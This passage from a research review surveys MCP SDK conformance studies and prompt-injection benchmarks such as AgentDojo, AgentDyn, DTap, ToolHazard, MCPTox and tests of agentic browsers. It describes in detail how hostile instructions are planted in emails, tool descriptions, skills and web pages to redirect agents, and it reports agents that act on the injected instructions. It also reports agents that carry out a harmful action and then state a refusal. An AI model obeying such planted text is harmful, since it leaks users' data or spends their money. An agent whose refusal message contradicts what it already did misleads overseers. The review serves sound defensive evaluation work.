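Both suites connect to a sample server and mostly send it valid messages, but a missing check can only be detected by sending a value it should have rejected. A test client built with an official SDK may be unable to send such a value, because its own validation can block it. The server sends costPriority to the client, so a test that only exercises servers doesn't check how the client handles it.

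The comparison is therefore rather lopsided. Sun and colleagues looked for a type of fault that the suites were not designed to find, and they did not report how MCPGuard would perform on what the suites do test, such as connection handling and login flows. They describe the methods as complementary, which seems right, but an implementation can still score 100% on conformance while containing known breaches of the specification. Schema-driven robustness tests could close part of this gap because they deliberately send invalid values, but a tester would still have trouble telling whether a fault came from the SDK or from the server's own code.

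#### From the SDK to public servers

To see whether the gaps affect deployed software, Sun and colleagues tested 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from suppliers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Using their own client, which did not block invalid values, they sent a malformed website address and a malformed icon address in the opening handshake. All 32 servers accepted both.

A third probe asked for a resource, such as a document, using a malformed identifier. Eleven servers could not be tested because they didn't offer this feature. Of the other 21, 15 rejected the identifier, 5 looked it up and reported that it didn't exist, and 1 accepted it. So the gaps do spread, but many developers add checks where their code uses the value. The website and icon addresses are descriptive details that a server may never use. Accepting malformed ones breaks the schema and shows that validation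 is missing, but it doesn't show that anyone could use the gap to do harm.

The probes depended on the opening handshake, which the July 2026 revision removed. The evaluation was complete by 10 July, before the updated SDKs came out. The results are therefore good evidence of how SDKs lose constraints, but weaker evidence of which constraints the current versions lack.

### Omissions across ten SDKs

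Yang and colleagues checked all ten official SDKs against the specification. They treat each clause as an action that a party must or should take under some condition. For instance, if a server's list of tools changes, the server should notify the client. In code, this becomes a function call that runs only when the condition is met.

This pattern looks much the same in any programming language. Their program parses each SDK and produces two lists in a shared format, one of function definitions and one of function calls with the conditions around them. A language model turns a clause into search terms, looks them up in the lists, and reads only the matching source code before deciding whether the SDK implements the clause. If its confidence is low, it tries new search terms and, as a last resort, searches the whole codebase. Checking 275 clauses in ten SDKs cost $541.87.

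The method works especially well on the notification rule. Both the Python and the TypeScript SDK define a function that sends the notification. The TypeScript SDK calls it whenever a tool is updated, but the Python SDK doesn't call it when a developer adds a tool.

#### How many omissions are real

The program reported 1,270 omissions. To check its accuracy, three experts reviewed 40 clauses for each SDK, 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had not. On average, 86% of the flagged omissions were real (precision), and the program found 87% of the real omissions in the sample (recall). Precision for the Python SDK was only 65%. If each SDK's sampled precision holds for all its reported omissions, about 1,100 of them are real, but this estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 flagged clauses per SDK.

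The published totals also contain small errors that don't affect the overall findings. The count for PHP is 211 in a table and 202 in the text, but only 202 is consistent with the PHP SDK implementing 73 of the 275 clauses.

The two studies' different standards probably explain why 86% of these omissions held up when so few of MCPGuard's behavioural candidates did. Yang and colleagues asked whether the SDK implements a clause, including optional ones. A MCPGuard candidate survived only if the SDK was responsible for a mandatory rule and no other part of the code enforced it. The 86% therefore measures how well the program finds missing features, not how often a missing feature is a defect.

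Yang and colleagues attribute the omissions to MCP's many optional clauses, which they say SDK developers feel free to skip, but their figures offer little support for this. The ten SDKs had 590 opportunities to omit one of the 59 unconditional requirements, and the program flagged 275 omissions, or 47%. They had 2,160 opportunities to omit one of the other 216 clauses, and the rows of the table add up to 995 omissions, or 46%. Most omissions concern optional or conditional clauses because most clauses are optional or conditional. Some of the unconditional requirements may be addressed to applications and not to SDKs, but the same could be true of the optional clauses.

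#### How many are exploitable

A language model then assessed whether an attacker could exploit each omission. It counted an omission as exploitable if the missing rule would have restricted a message's content or timing. By this test, 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions were exploitable.

The filter passes 99.6% of its input, so it doesn't separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones. Nearly every clause in a messaging protocol restricts what a party sends or when it sends it, so almost any omission will count as exploitable. The researchers did not measure an error rate for this step. If only about 1,100 of the omissions are real, well over a hundred of those labeled exploitable concern rules that the SDK does follow.

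The notification rule illustrates the problem. The researchers assume that the attacker controls the server. Because the Python SDK sends no notice when a tool's description changes, the attacker can add hostile instructions to it without the client learning of the change. Fixing the SDK would help honest servers keep their clients up to date, but it would do almost nothing to stop this attacker, who could remove the notice from an SDK that sends it or write a server without any SDK. A better defence is for the client to compare the tool list with the version that the user approved. A tester can make a similar comparison from outside. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a scan of live servers, requests the list twice and looks for changes that came without notice.

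An omission in the victim's client is more serious, because the attacker doesn't control that code and a fix in the SDK would protect the user. MCP requires clients to send a server only login tokens issued by that server's own authorization system. The Python SDK checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not who had issued it, so a client could send one server a token meant for another. This rule is also mandatory (a MUST in the specification), so optional wording can't explain the omission.

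An implementation that omits an optional clause may not be defective. The specification recommends letting users configure how often the two sides send "ping" messages, which test whether a connection is alive. The Python SDK had no such setting. Yang and colleagues present this as a possible way to overload a server or client, but the SDK conformed to the specification, and the maintainers gave the report their lowest priority.

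#### What the maintainers accepted

The researchers submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20:

| Recipient | Reports | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | 1 |

Five of the Python reports received high priority, and three of those were rated P0, the highest level. The maintainers marked the other five as duplicates of work under way on conformance testing.

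This is a good acceptance rate for bug reports, but it is weak evidence that the problems are exploitable. The public reports left out any method of attack and described each problem as a missing feature. Acceptance usually meant that a report was labelled "ready for work", which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines as having enough information to start. On the silent tool changes, MCP's security team replied, "We agree that servers should declare this as a best practice." Most of the reports also went to one SDK, so we can infer little from them about the hundreds of omissions in the Swift, Ruby and PHP libraries.

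The maintainers' priorities ranged from P0, for severe vulnerabilities and failures of core functions, to P3, for rare cases and nice-to-haves. This ranking is more useful than the one the filter produced. The maintainers also asked for runnable tests that demonstrate each failure, which would let anyone check a model's judgement about code.

### Checking a model of the protocol

A specification can also be unsafe itself, even when the software follows it exactly. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) look for such cases by mathematically modeling MCP and four other agent protocols, including A2A, which Google introduced so that agents can delegate tasks to each other.

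They first extract the clauses that affect security and record each one's strength, its source and who must obey it. They took 37 clauses from MCP's documents. Yang and colleagues counted 275, and MCPGuard extracted 485, counting only behavioural rules. The studies used different versions of the specification and different definitions of a rule, so any figures for the share of the specification covered are hard to compare.

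Next, they translate the clauses into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. They keep three kinds of step apart: those that the protocol permits, accidents such as an expired credential, and actions by an attacker. They then state 11 security principles as invariants, meaning conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. One of them is:

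session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"

The invariant requires that a session's credentials stop working once session *s* has closed. A program called a model checker goes through every reachable state of a small version of the system, with two or three agents and two capabilities. If the protocol lets a client open a session, obtain a credential and close the session, but never revokes the credential, the checker will reach a state that breaks the invariant and print the steps that led there. A second program converts those steps into calls to a real SDK to test whether the software behaves the same way.

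Zheng and Zhang checked five protocols against 11 principles and found 33 violations out of a possible 55. They also ran 42 tests on live SDKs and reference servers and report that the tests confirmed violations in real software. They have not published how many of the tests failed, or which ones, because they are still disclosing the findings to developers.

Not all of the 33 violations break a requirement of the protocol. Zheng and Zhang distinguish between principles that a protocol requires, principles that it recommends, and principles that they think it should have. Of the nine examples they classify, two are requirements, three are recommendations, and four have no basis in the protocol's text. They don't give this breakdown for all 33. The distinction matters to an SDK's maintainers because they can fix a breach of a requirement, but if the protocol lacks the requirement, they can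 only pass the complaint on.

Even their clearest case is open to argument. MCP requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, and they class the reference SDK's failure to do so as a violation. But the clause applies to servers, and a general-purpose library can't easily determine which outputs are safe for a mail tool or a weather tool. Their invariant is also much stronger than the clause. It requires that no outside input can ever alter the system's instructions, which a server could fail to guarantee even if it sanitised diligently.

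In the most novel part of the work, Zheng and Zhang modelled five combinations of protocols. Suppose the office assistant reads mail through MCP and delegates tasks to other agents through A2A, with a bridge program connecting the two protocols. A hostile email could then lead the assistant to give another agent more authority than the employee had granted, even though neither protocol's rules mention the other. Across the five combinations, 20 of 21 invariants failed.

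The failure rate is this high partly because of how they built the models. No protocol they examined sets security rules for bridges, and the models include an attacker who can compromise one, so any invariant that depends on the bridge behaving safely will almost certainly fail. The failures do establish that the specifications lack these rules, and the printed steps show how damage could spread. But the failure rate doesn't measure how often real bridges are vulnerable, because developers can add protections that no specification requires.

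Unlike the other methods, model checking covers every possible behaviour of the small system it explores. But a clean result may not hold for a larger system, and any result depends on an accurate translation from prose into TLA+, which still requires human judgement. Each result also applies to only one version of a protocol. MCP's July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions, so the invariant about closed sessions no longer has an obvious meaning there.

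### Valid messages with hostile content

These methods all test whether software follows the rules for messages, but an attacker can mislead the model without breaking any of those rules. For example, the schema requires a tool's description to be a string, so a description containing an instruction to forward the user's mail is valid.

Even if the mail server's SDK had no conformance gaps, a search could return an email from a stranger with instructions to send the sales figures to an outside address. The server would have checked the client's token, validated the search request and returned a well-formed result with every required field, so the official suite, MCPGuard and a schema-driven tester would report no fault. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction between conformance and content when they place their work at an earlier boundary, where an SDK decides whether to accept a message.

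Servers must sanitise outputs, but a filter that passes its tests can still miss new wordings, as Krakauer and Schaad pointed out. The server also cannot reliably distinguish hostile instructions from the legitimate requests that employees receive by email every day. Whether a planted instruction does harm depends on how the model responds and what the harness then allows, so a tester has to run the whole agent and watch what it does.

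## Benchmarks that plant hostile content in tools

Researchers usually run a controlled experiment in a simulated workplace, which might include a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account. They give an agent a legitimate task and plant an attacker's instruction somewhere the agent is likely to look, such as the body of an email. When the agent stops, a rule checks the final state of the workplace, or the record of the agent's calls, to decide whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker gained anything. The simulation puts no real mail at risk, and researchers can reset it to run the same case on another model.

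### The design of AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office suite with mail, calendar and file storage, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, and a bank. Their 74 tools read and change stored data, so a payment the agent makes stays in the account's records. InjecAgent, a slightly earlier benchmark, is simpler because it gives the model a single prepared tool result, while an agent in AgentDojo has to work out which tools to call. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases built from 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

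AgentDojo gives each user task and each attacker goal a short program that checks whether the agent carried it out. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file, while the attacker wants money sent to another account. AgentDojo also stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, which helps researchers put the planted text where the agent will read it.

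Within each workplace, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. The counts for the later version come from *SecOPD* (2026), a proposed defence:

| Workplace | User tasks (2024) | Attacker's goals (2024) | Cases (2024) | Cases (version 1.2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
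| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** | **949** |

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate per case and measures utility both with and without an attack. Utility under attack counts only cases in which the agent completes the task despite the planted text and causes no harmful side effects.

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases. Attack success rates varied a lot between workplaces. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack workplace succeeded 92% of the time, but attacks with one travel goal, which combined two unrelated actions, never succeeded. The success rate against GPT-4o fell from 45.8% to 23.2% when the planted message addressed the user by the wrong name.

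More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this may not be surprising, because a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting the instruction. As a control, AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that this shows what the agent could achieve under the best conditions. If a model can't send money when its own user asks, its failure to send it for an attacker is very weak evidence that it resists the attack.

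### What a score of zero would show

Suppose an agent gets through all 629 cases without a breach. If the cases were independent and each had the same chance *p* of a breach, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^629. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/629) ≈ 0.0048

so the 95% upper bound on the breach rate is about 0.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.) A rate this low can still matter. An attacker who sent 1,000 such emails could expect about five breaches.

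But the cases are not independent, because they reuse 27 attacker goals. If the outcome depended only on the goal, there would effectively be 27 tests, and the same formula would give an upper bound of 10.5%. The cases also share user tasks and, in a typical run, one style of attack message, so 0.5% is the most optimistic upper bound for a perfect score.

Even that bound covers only the attacks in the set. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo's workplaces, placing identical hostile text in either the result or the description of a tool that the attacker controlled. When the text was in results, GPT-5.4 had no breaches in 403 runs, which put the upper bound on its breach rate at about 0.7%. When the text was in descriptions, the attack succeeded in 18% to 41% of runs, depending on the workplace. Part of this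 gap could arise because the model always receives the description but sees the result only if the agent calls the tool. Either way, testing only tool results would have missed the model's vulnerability to hostile descriptions.

Averages also depend on the mix of cases. Attacks through tool results succeeded least often in the office suite, at 10.2% averaged over the 13 models, compared with 58.2% in Slack. The office suite has grown from 38% of AgentDojo's cases to 59%. If the rates that Sakib and colleagues measured in each suite stayed the same, this change alone would lower the overall attack success rate from about 32% to 25%. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore differ even if the agents are equally vulnerable.

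### When the verdict is wrong

Debenedetti and colleagues use programs to judge results because a language model judge would also read the hostile text, and an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Programs aren't vulnerable to this, but a programmer can still write the wrong check.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found two problems in AgentDojo. In some cases the planted text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. In others the check for task completion was too strict. One Slack task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, whose inbox had to contain exactly one new message. An agent that sent the correct summary and then a second message failed. Some of this strictness may have been deliberate, since AgentDojo's definition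 of utility under attack requires the agent to complete the task without harmful side effects, but a second message isn't necessarily harmful. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected these cases, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

They found a much larger error in Agent Security Bench, another widely used benchmark. It counted an attack as successful if the agent called a tool belonging to the attacker, but also forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. Once GPT-4o could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The utility score could make models look more capable than they were, because it checked only whether the agent had called certain tools, and a model could get full marks by calling all of them.

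Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using scores from Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, which doesn't measure utility, and use their corrected AgentDojo instead. They have an interest in this recommendation because they were also proposing a defence, but their correction to Agent Security Bench concerns an undefended agent, so it doesn't depend on how good their defence is.

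Yes-or-no verdicts also hide partial harm. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises four of five benchmarks for relying mainly on them. For example, the travel goal that never succeeded required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of the two. AgentDojo scores this as a failed attack, although the user may still have to pay for the hotel.

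### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

An agent can plan many of AgentDojo's tasks from the user's request alone. To pay a bill, for example, it reads the file and sends the money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. This favours defences that fix the plan before the agent reads any outside content. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence can ignore every outside instruction with little effect on how many tasks the agent completes.

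AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, software development on GitHub, and daily life. Every one requires replanning and includes at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and pairing them with 28 attacker's goals gives 560 cases. Li and colleagues tested 12 models and ten defences. With GPT-4o, some of the results were:

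| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | A classifier looks for hostile text in tool results | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | The agent selects its tools before reading anything | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT | The agent plans first, and a validator reviews departures from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
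| CaMeL | Turns the user's request into a fixed program with rules on data flow | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 73% utility for Tool Filter with the same model, and they cite a published figure of 54% for CaMeL. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real use. I expect the situation in most offices to be less bleak.

None of the tasks in AgentDyn can be completed with a fixed plan, while almost all of those in AgentDojo suit one. Ordinary work includes both kinds. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn means that it can't do open-ended tasks, but it may still be a sensible choice for paying routine bills.

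A low attack success rate can be misleading, because an agent that fails early in a task may never reach the planted text. Without defenses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had almost identical attack success rates, about 11.9%, but when there was no attack, Claude completed 60% of the tasks and Llama completed 10%.

Li and colleagues also changed where the attacker can write. One AgentDojo task sends the agent to the website of a user called Dora, where the planted instruction sits in the main text. They object that Dora has no reason to attack her own site, so a defence can't determine whether the instruction is hers. In AgentDyn the attacker can write only in the page's advertising banner, which outsiders can buy. This is a more believable position for an attacker, although it leaves out hacked sites.

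Li and colleagues also made the test less realistic by telling the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to ask and this lowered their utility. The scores therefore apply to agents without user confirmation, a safeguard that MCP recommends.

### Loosely worded requests in business software

AgentRedBench, by Dingeto and Leeney, has 215 scenarios covering 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Fifty of the scenarios chain several services. The attacks avoid obvious commands and exploit details the user left unspecified, such as who "the account owner" is.

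Success rates ranged from 32% to 81%, with a large difference even between models from one company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 79.5%. The user's wording made an even bigger difference. Two of the five attack types succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model, because the user had set an explicit limit, such as telling the agent to update only the description. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, likewise found agents most vulnerable when the user named no action and deferred to whatever the content said. Changing only how precisely users word their requests can therefore raise or lower a benchmark's attack success rate.

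Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged them, which could have biased the verdicts. It disagreed with the second judge, GPT-5.4, in 14 cases, and in 11 of these GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had found none. If GPT-5.4 was right, Haiku was slightly too lenient towards the agents and did not exaggerate its own success as an attacker. The paper is also inconsistent about the denominator. One passage excludes scenarios in which the attacking model failed to produce a valid attack, and another counts them as failed attacks. This affects up to 14 scenarios per model, or 6.5% of the set.

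Dingeto and Leeney, of the company StackOne, also trained a guard that screens tool results before the agent reads them. The guard is a small classifier with 142 million parameters, trained on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless examples. It lowered the attack success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on three vulnerable models and raised no false alarms on the real harmless content they tested. The training attacks came from the benchmark itself, so the guard might have memorised them. To check, the researchers withheld four services from training, along with all attacks written by OpenAI and Google models, and report that the protection extended to both. They chose a small classifier because these attacks share recognisable surface patterns, but an attacker who knows this can try to avoid those patterns.

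The researchers keep the scenarios private so that they don't end up in models' training data. Developers submit an agent through the maintainers and receive overall scores. This should keep the benchmark useful for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for faulty verdicts like those Bhagwatkar and colleagues found elsewhere.

### More routes into the agent

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger set of workplaces, with over 50 simulated services in 14 domains, from finance and medicine to software development. The simulated services copy the names, descriptions, input formats and outputs of the real services' MCP tools. This makes the results more likely to carry over to real products, but confirming that would require a comparison with the real services.

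The benchmark has 2,806 harmless tasks and 3,876 attacks. In 1,998 of the attacks the user is innocent and a third party plants the hostile text, which can be in a service's data, a tool's description, a skill (a packaged set of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them) or a combination of these. In the other 1,878, the user is the attacker. The verdict programs look for consequences in the simulated services, such as an unauthorised payment. The attack success rates per task were:

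| Harness | Model | Third party attacks | User attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
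| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, but third-party attacks succeed less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. They may have been comparing only agents that complete at least 75% of the harmless tasks, a threshold they use in the same passage.

These rates don't estimate how often a typical attack works. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to break an agent running GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's harness, and the benchmark kept only the attacks that succeeded. This selection raises the rates, but nobody adapted the attacks to the agents in the table, which lowers them. The selection might also disadvantage OpenAI's models and harness, since the attacks had already beaten a closely related agent. However, Gemini 3 Pro in Google's harness did worse than any of them against third parties.

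Attacks through skills and tool descriptions succeeded more often than attacks through the services' data. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat data as external and trust skills and tool descriptions more. This would fit with how OpenAI's interface puts tool descriptions beside the developer's instructions, as described earlier.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents in the OpenAI and Google harnesses often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. They think this happens because the model issues several calls in one batch before it has considered each one. A judge that looked only at the agent's final message would record a refusal, even if checking the bank account would show that the money was gone.

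### Generated workplaces and ageing attacks

Building workplaces by hand is slow. DTap took about 16,000 hours of expert work. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, had language models do most of the construction:

1. A model reads sample tasks, infers what kind of system they need, and writes it as a working program with stored data, rules and tools.
2. One agent calls the tools while another checks the results, and the researchers discard workplaces that fail too often.
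3. A model fills the workplace with data and writes long tasks for it.
4. The attacking program looks for text fields that one tool can write and another can read. It keeps those that an agent actually reads during the harmless task, and plants the hostile text there.
5. A model breaks the task and the attacker's goal into conditions, and writes a program to check each condition against the final state.

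The benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 workplaces, with 512 tools and about 16 steps per task. Checking programs produce the verdicts without a judge when the test runs, but GPT-4.1-mini wrote these programs, so its mistakes could be built into them. Mou and colleagues had people validate the workplaces, tasks and checks. The scores use the share of conditions met, so a half-completed attack can add to the attack success rate. This captures partial harm, which AgentDojo ignores, but makes the two benchmarks' rates hard to compare.

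Mou and colleagues wrapped the hostile instructions in six styles, one of which combines techniques from older benchmarks:

| Model | Older combined style | Most successful of the six styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7% | 43.2% |

A benchmark that used only the older style would have made all four models look safe. Fixed attacks become less effective as developers train models against them. Li and colleagues highlighted older models in AgentDyn because they thought newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack message. They concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models, but say their main aim was to measure whether defences leave an agent useful. Fixed attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Ma and colleagues tested a filter that had blocked every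 fixed attack on one model, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once their program could adapt them.

A model might also recognise the simulated workplace, perhaps from its dummy data, and behave more carefully there than in a real office. Scores from simulations alone can't rule this out. A model's familiarity with an attack message is a related problem, but it is easier to study because researchers can change the message and keep the workplace the same, as Mou and colleagues did.

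Attacks also succeeded more often when the agent met the hostile text early in the task, when the text came near the end of a tool's result, and when the result was free text instead of a structured format such as JSON. Two benchmarks with the same attacks could report quite different success rates just because their tools format results differently.

Mou and colleagues describe ToolHazard as a reproducible stress test and acknowledge that it doesn't invent new styles of attack. They warn against reading its scores as direct estimates of risk in real products. The test set supports this caution because they kept only the 28 of 51 candidate workplaces where hostile text could reach the agent during a task, so the rates apply to agents already exposed.

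### Poisoned descriptions and the applications that show them

MCPTox, a 2026 benchmark, puts the hostile text in tool descriptions, whereas most of these benchmarks put it in tool results. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises its design and results. MCPTox uses 353 real tools from 45 live MCP servers and three attack templates to produce 1,312 cases in ten risk categories. Of the 20 agents tested, the one running o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. An agent that doesn't refuse may still ignore the poisoned description and do what the user asked, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a high attack success rate.

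Models can rank quite differently depending on whether the hostile text is in tool descriptions or tool results. When Sakib and colleagues moved the same text from results to descriptions, 35 of the 78 pairs of models swapped order. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. For most models, testing only tool results understated the worse of the two rates by very little (the median was 1.4 percentage points), but for a few it missed nearly everything. Sakib and colleagues used one main family of attack text, so other wording could produce a different order.

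Repeating the user's request after each tool call also affected the two routes differently. On three models in the banking workplace, it reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. A filter that withheld tools, along with their descriptions, stopped every attack through both routes but reduced utility from 64.6% to 27.1%.

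The application around the model also affects what a poisoned tool description can do. Huang and colleagues tried four tool-poisoning attacks on seven MCP clients, including Claude Desktop, Cline and Gemini CLI. Five of the seven did not check descriptions for hostile content before passing them to the model, and MCP doesn't require them to. Approval dialogs gave limited protection. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed all of a call's inputs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. The researchers assumed that users usually approve requests without inspecting them carefully, so a careful user would do better than the results suggest.

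They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every client except Gemini CLI, and conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Because they barely varied the model, their design can show that clients matter, but not that clients matter more than models. DTap varied both, and its figures suggest the opposite. For third-party attacks, moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's harness to OpenClaw changed the success rate by 11 percentage points, while changing the model inside OpenClaw changed it by up to 24 points.

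### Which boundaries the benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | Boundary tested | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool result to model | Tool descriptions |
| InjecAgent | Tool result to model | The agent's planning, and utility |
| AgentDyn | Tool result to model | Tool descriptions, and the user's chance to confirm |
| AgentRedBench | Tool result to model | Tool descriptions, and hostile users |
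| DTap | User, tool description and tool result to model | Attacks adapted to each agent tested |
| ToolHazard | Tool result to model | Tool descriptions, and web pages |
| MCPTox | Tool description to model | Tool results |
| Comparison of MCP clients | Tool description to model, including the client's own checks | Tool results, and differences between models |

All of these benchmarks test whose instructions the model follows. They don't test whether a server checks the caller's credentials, so an agent with a perfect score could still be connected to a mail server that accepts anyone's token. They don't test the environment boundary either. DTap's workplaces include terminals and whole operating systems, and its verdict programs can detect that the agent ran a destructive command, but a company would need a separate test to find out whether its sandbox would have contained the damage.

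## Tests of agents that use browsers

The office assistant's mail tool can only do what its developer programmed, such as searching an inbox or sending a message. An agent that controls a browser can click any button and fill in any form on any site it can open. If the employee is signed in to a site, the site treats the agent's requests as the employee's own.

Strangers write much of what a browser agent reads. Depending on the agent's design, it receives a page as code (HTML), plain text, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is the outline of headings, links and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers. The format affects which attacks a model detects. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot hostile instructions in different versions of the same pages. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78 out of 100 on its best text version and 38 on screenshots,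 on a scale that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. A good result for an agent that reads text is therefore weak evidence about one that reads screenshots.

### The same-origin rule

Browsers have long used the same-origin rule to keep sites apart. The rule stops a script on a page from one origin from reading a page from another, where an origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port number. If the employee has a bank's site open in one tab and a hostile site in the next, the hostile site's scripts can't read the bank balance. The rule restricts only software, so the employee can still copy the balance and paste it anywhere.

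An agent can do this copying without the employee. After it reads the bank's page, the balance stays in its context, and text planted on the hostile page may then lead it to type the balance into a form. The browser treats this as ordinary typing, so the rule never applies. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that the rule becomes only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

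They tested seven browsers in early 2026 with their own test pages, and checked whether each agent read tabs and frames (pages embedded in other pages) from a different origin:

| Browser agent | Frames from other origins | Tabs from other origins |
|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission |
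| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |

A "yes" does not by itself mean a breach, since a user who wants a summary of two tabs needs the agent to read both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft between sites only on Atlas in Agent Mode. For Chrome, Claude and Comet, they showed that the preconditions for it exist if an injection succeeds. A "no" may reflect a refusal by the model that different wording would overcome. Firefox's "no" is more reliable because the browser gives the model only the outer page's text.

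Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carry data from one site to another. The agent first works on a page with private information, such as a synthetic inbox, and then on a page from another site where an attacker has planted text. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the targeted data into the second page. ChatGPT Atlas with GPT-5.5 did this in 99 of 150 runs.

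The attack success rate depended heavily on how much of the page the attacker controlled. Attacks on BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running GPT-5.4 succeeded an average of 98% of the time when the attacker owned a whole Google Form, and 20% when the attacker could only post on Reddit. Part of this gap may arise because the user had sent the agent to the form to enter information anyway.

Without planted text, the agents never carried data from one page to the next in this way. But Wang and colleagues found violations in every run of another test that had no attacker. The user asked for a summary of a page that had a private page from another site embedded in it, and the agent typed the summary into the outer page. It is debatable whether this was unauthorised, because the user had asked for a summary of the whole page.

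Agentic browsers can also have security flaws outside the model. Modern browsers run each site in a separate process, so a hostile page that takes over its own process can't reach the others. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions, and all nine accepted forged user requests from a compromised page process. Training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't help, because the forged request appears to come from the user. But the attacker must first exploit a serious bug in the browser, which is much harder than posting a malicious comment.

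### Starting an attack and finishing it

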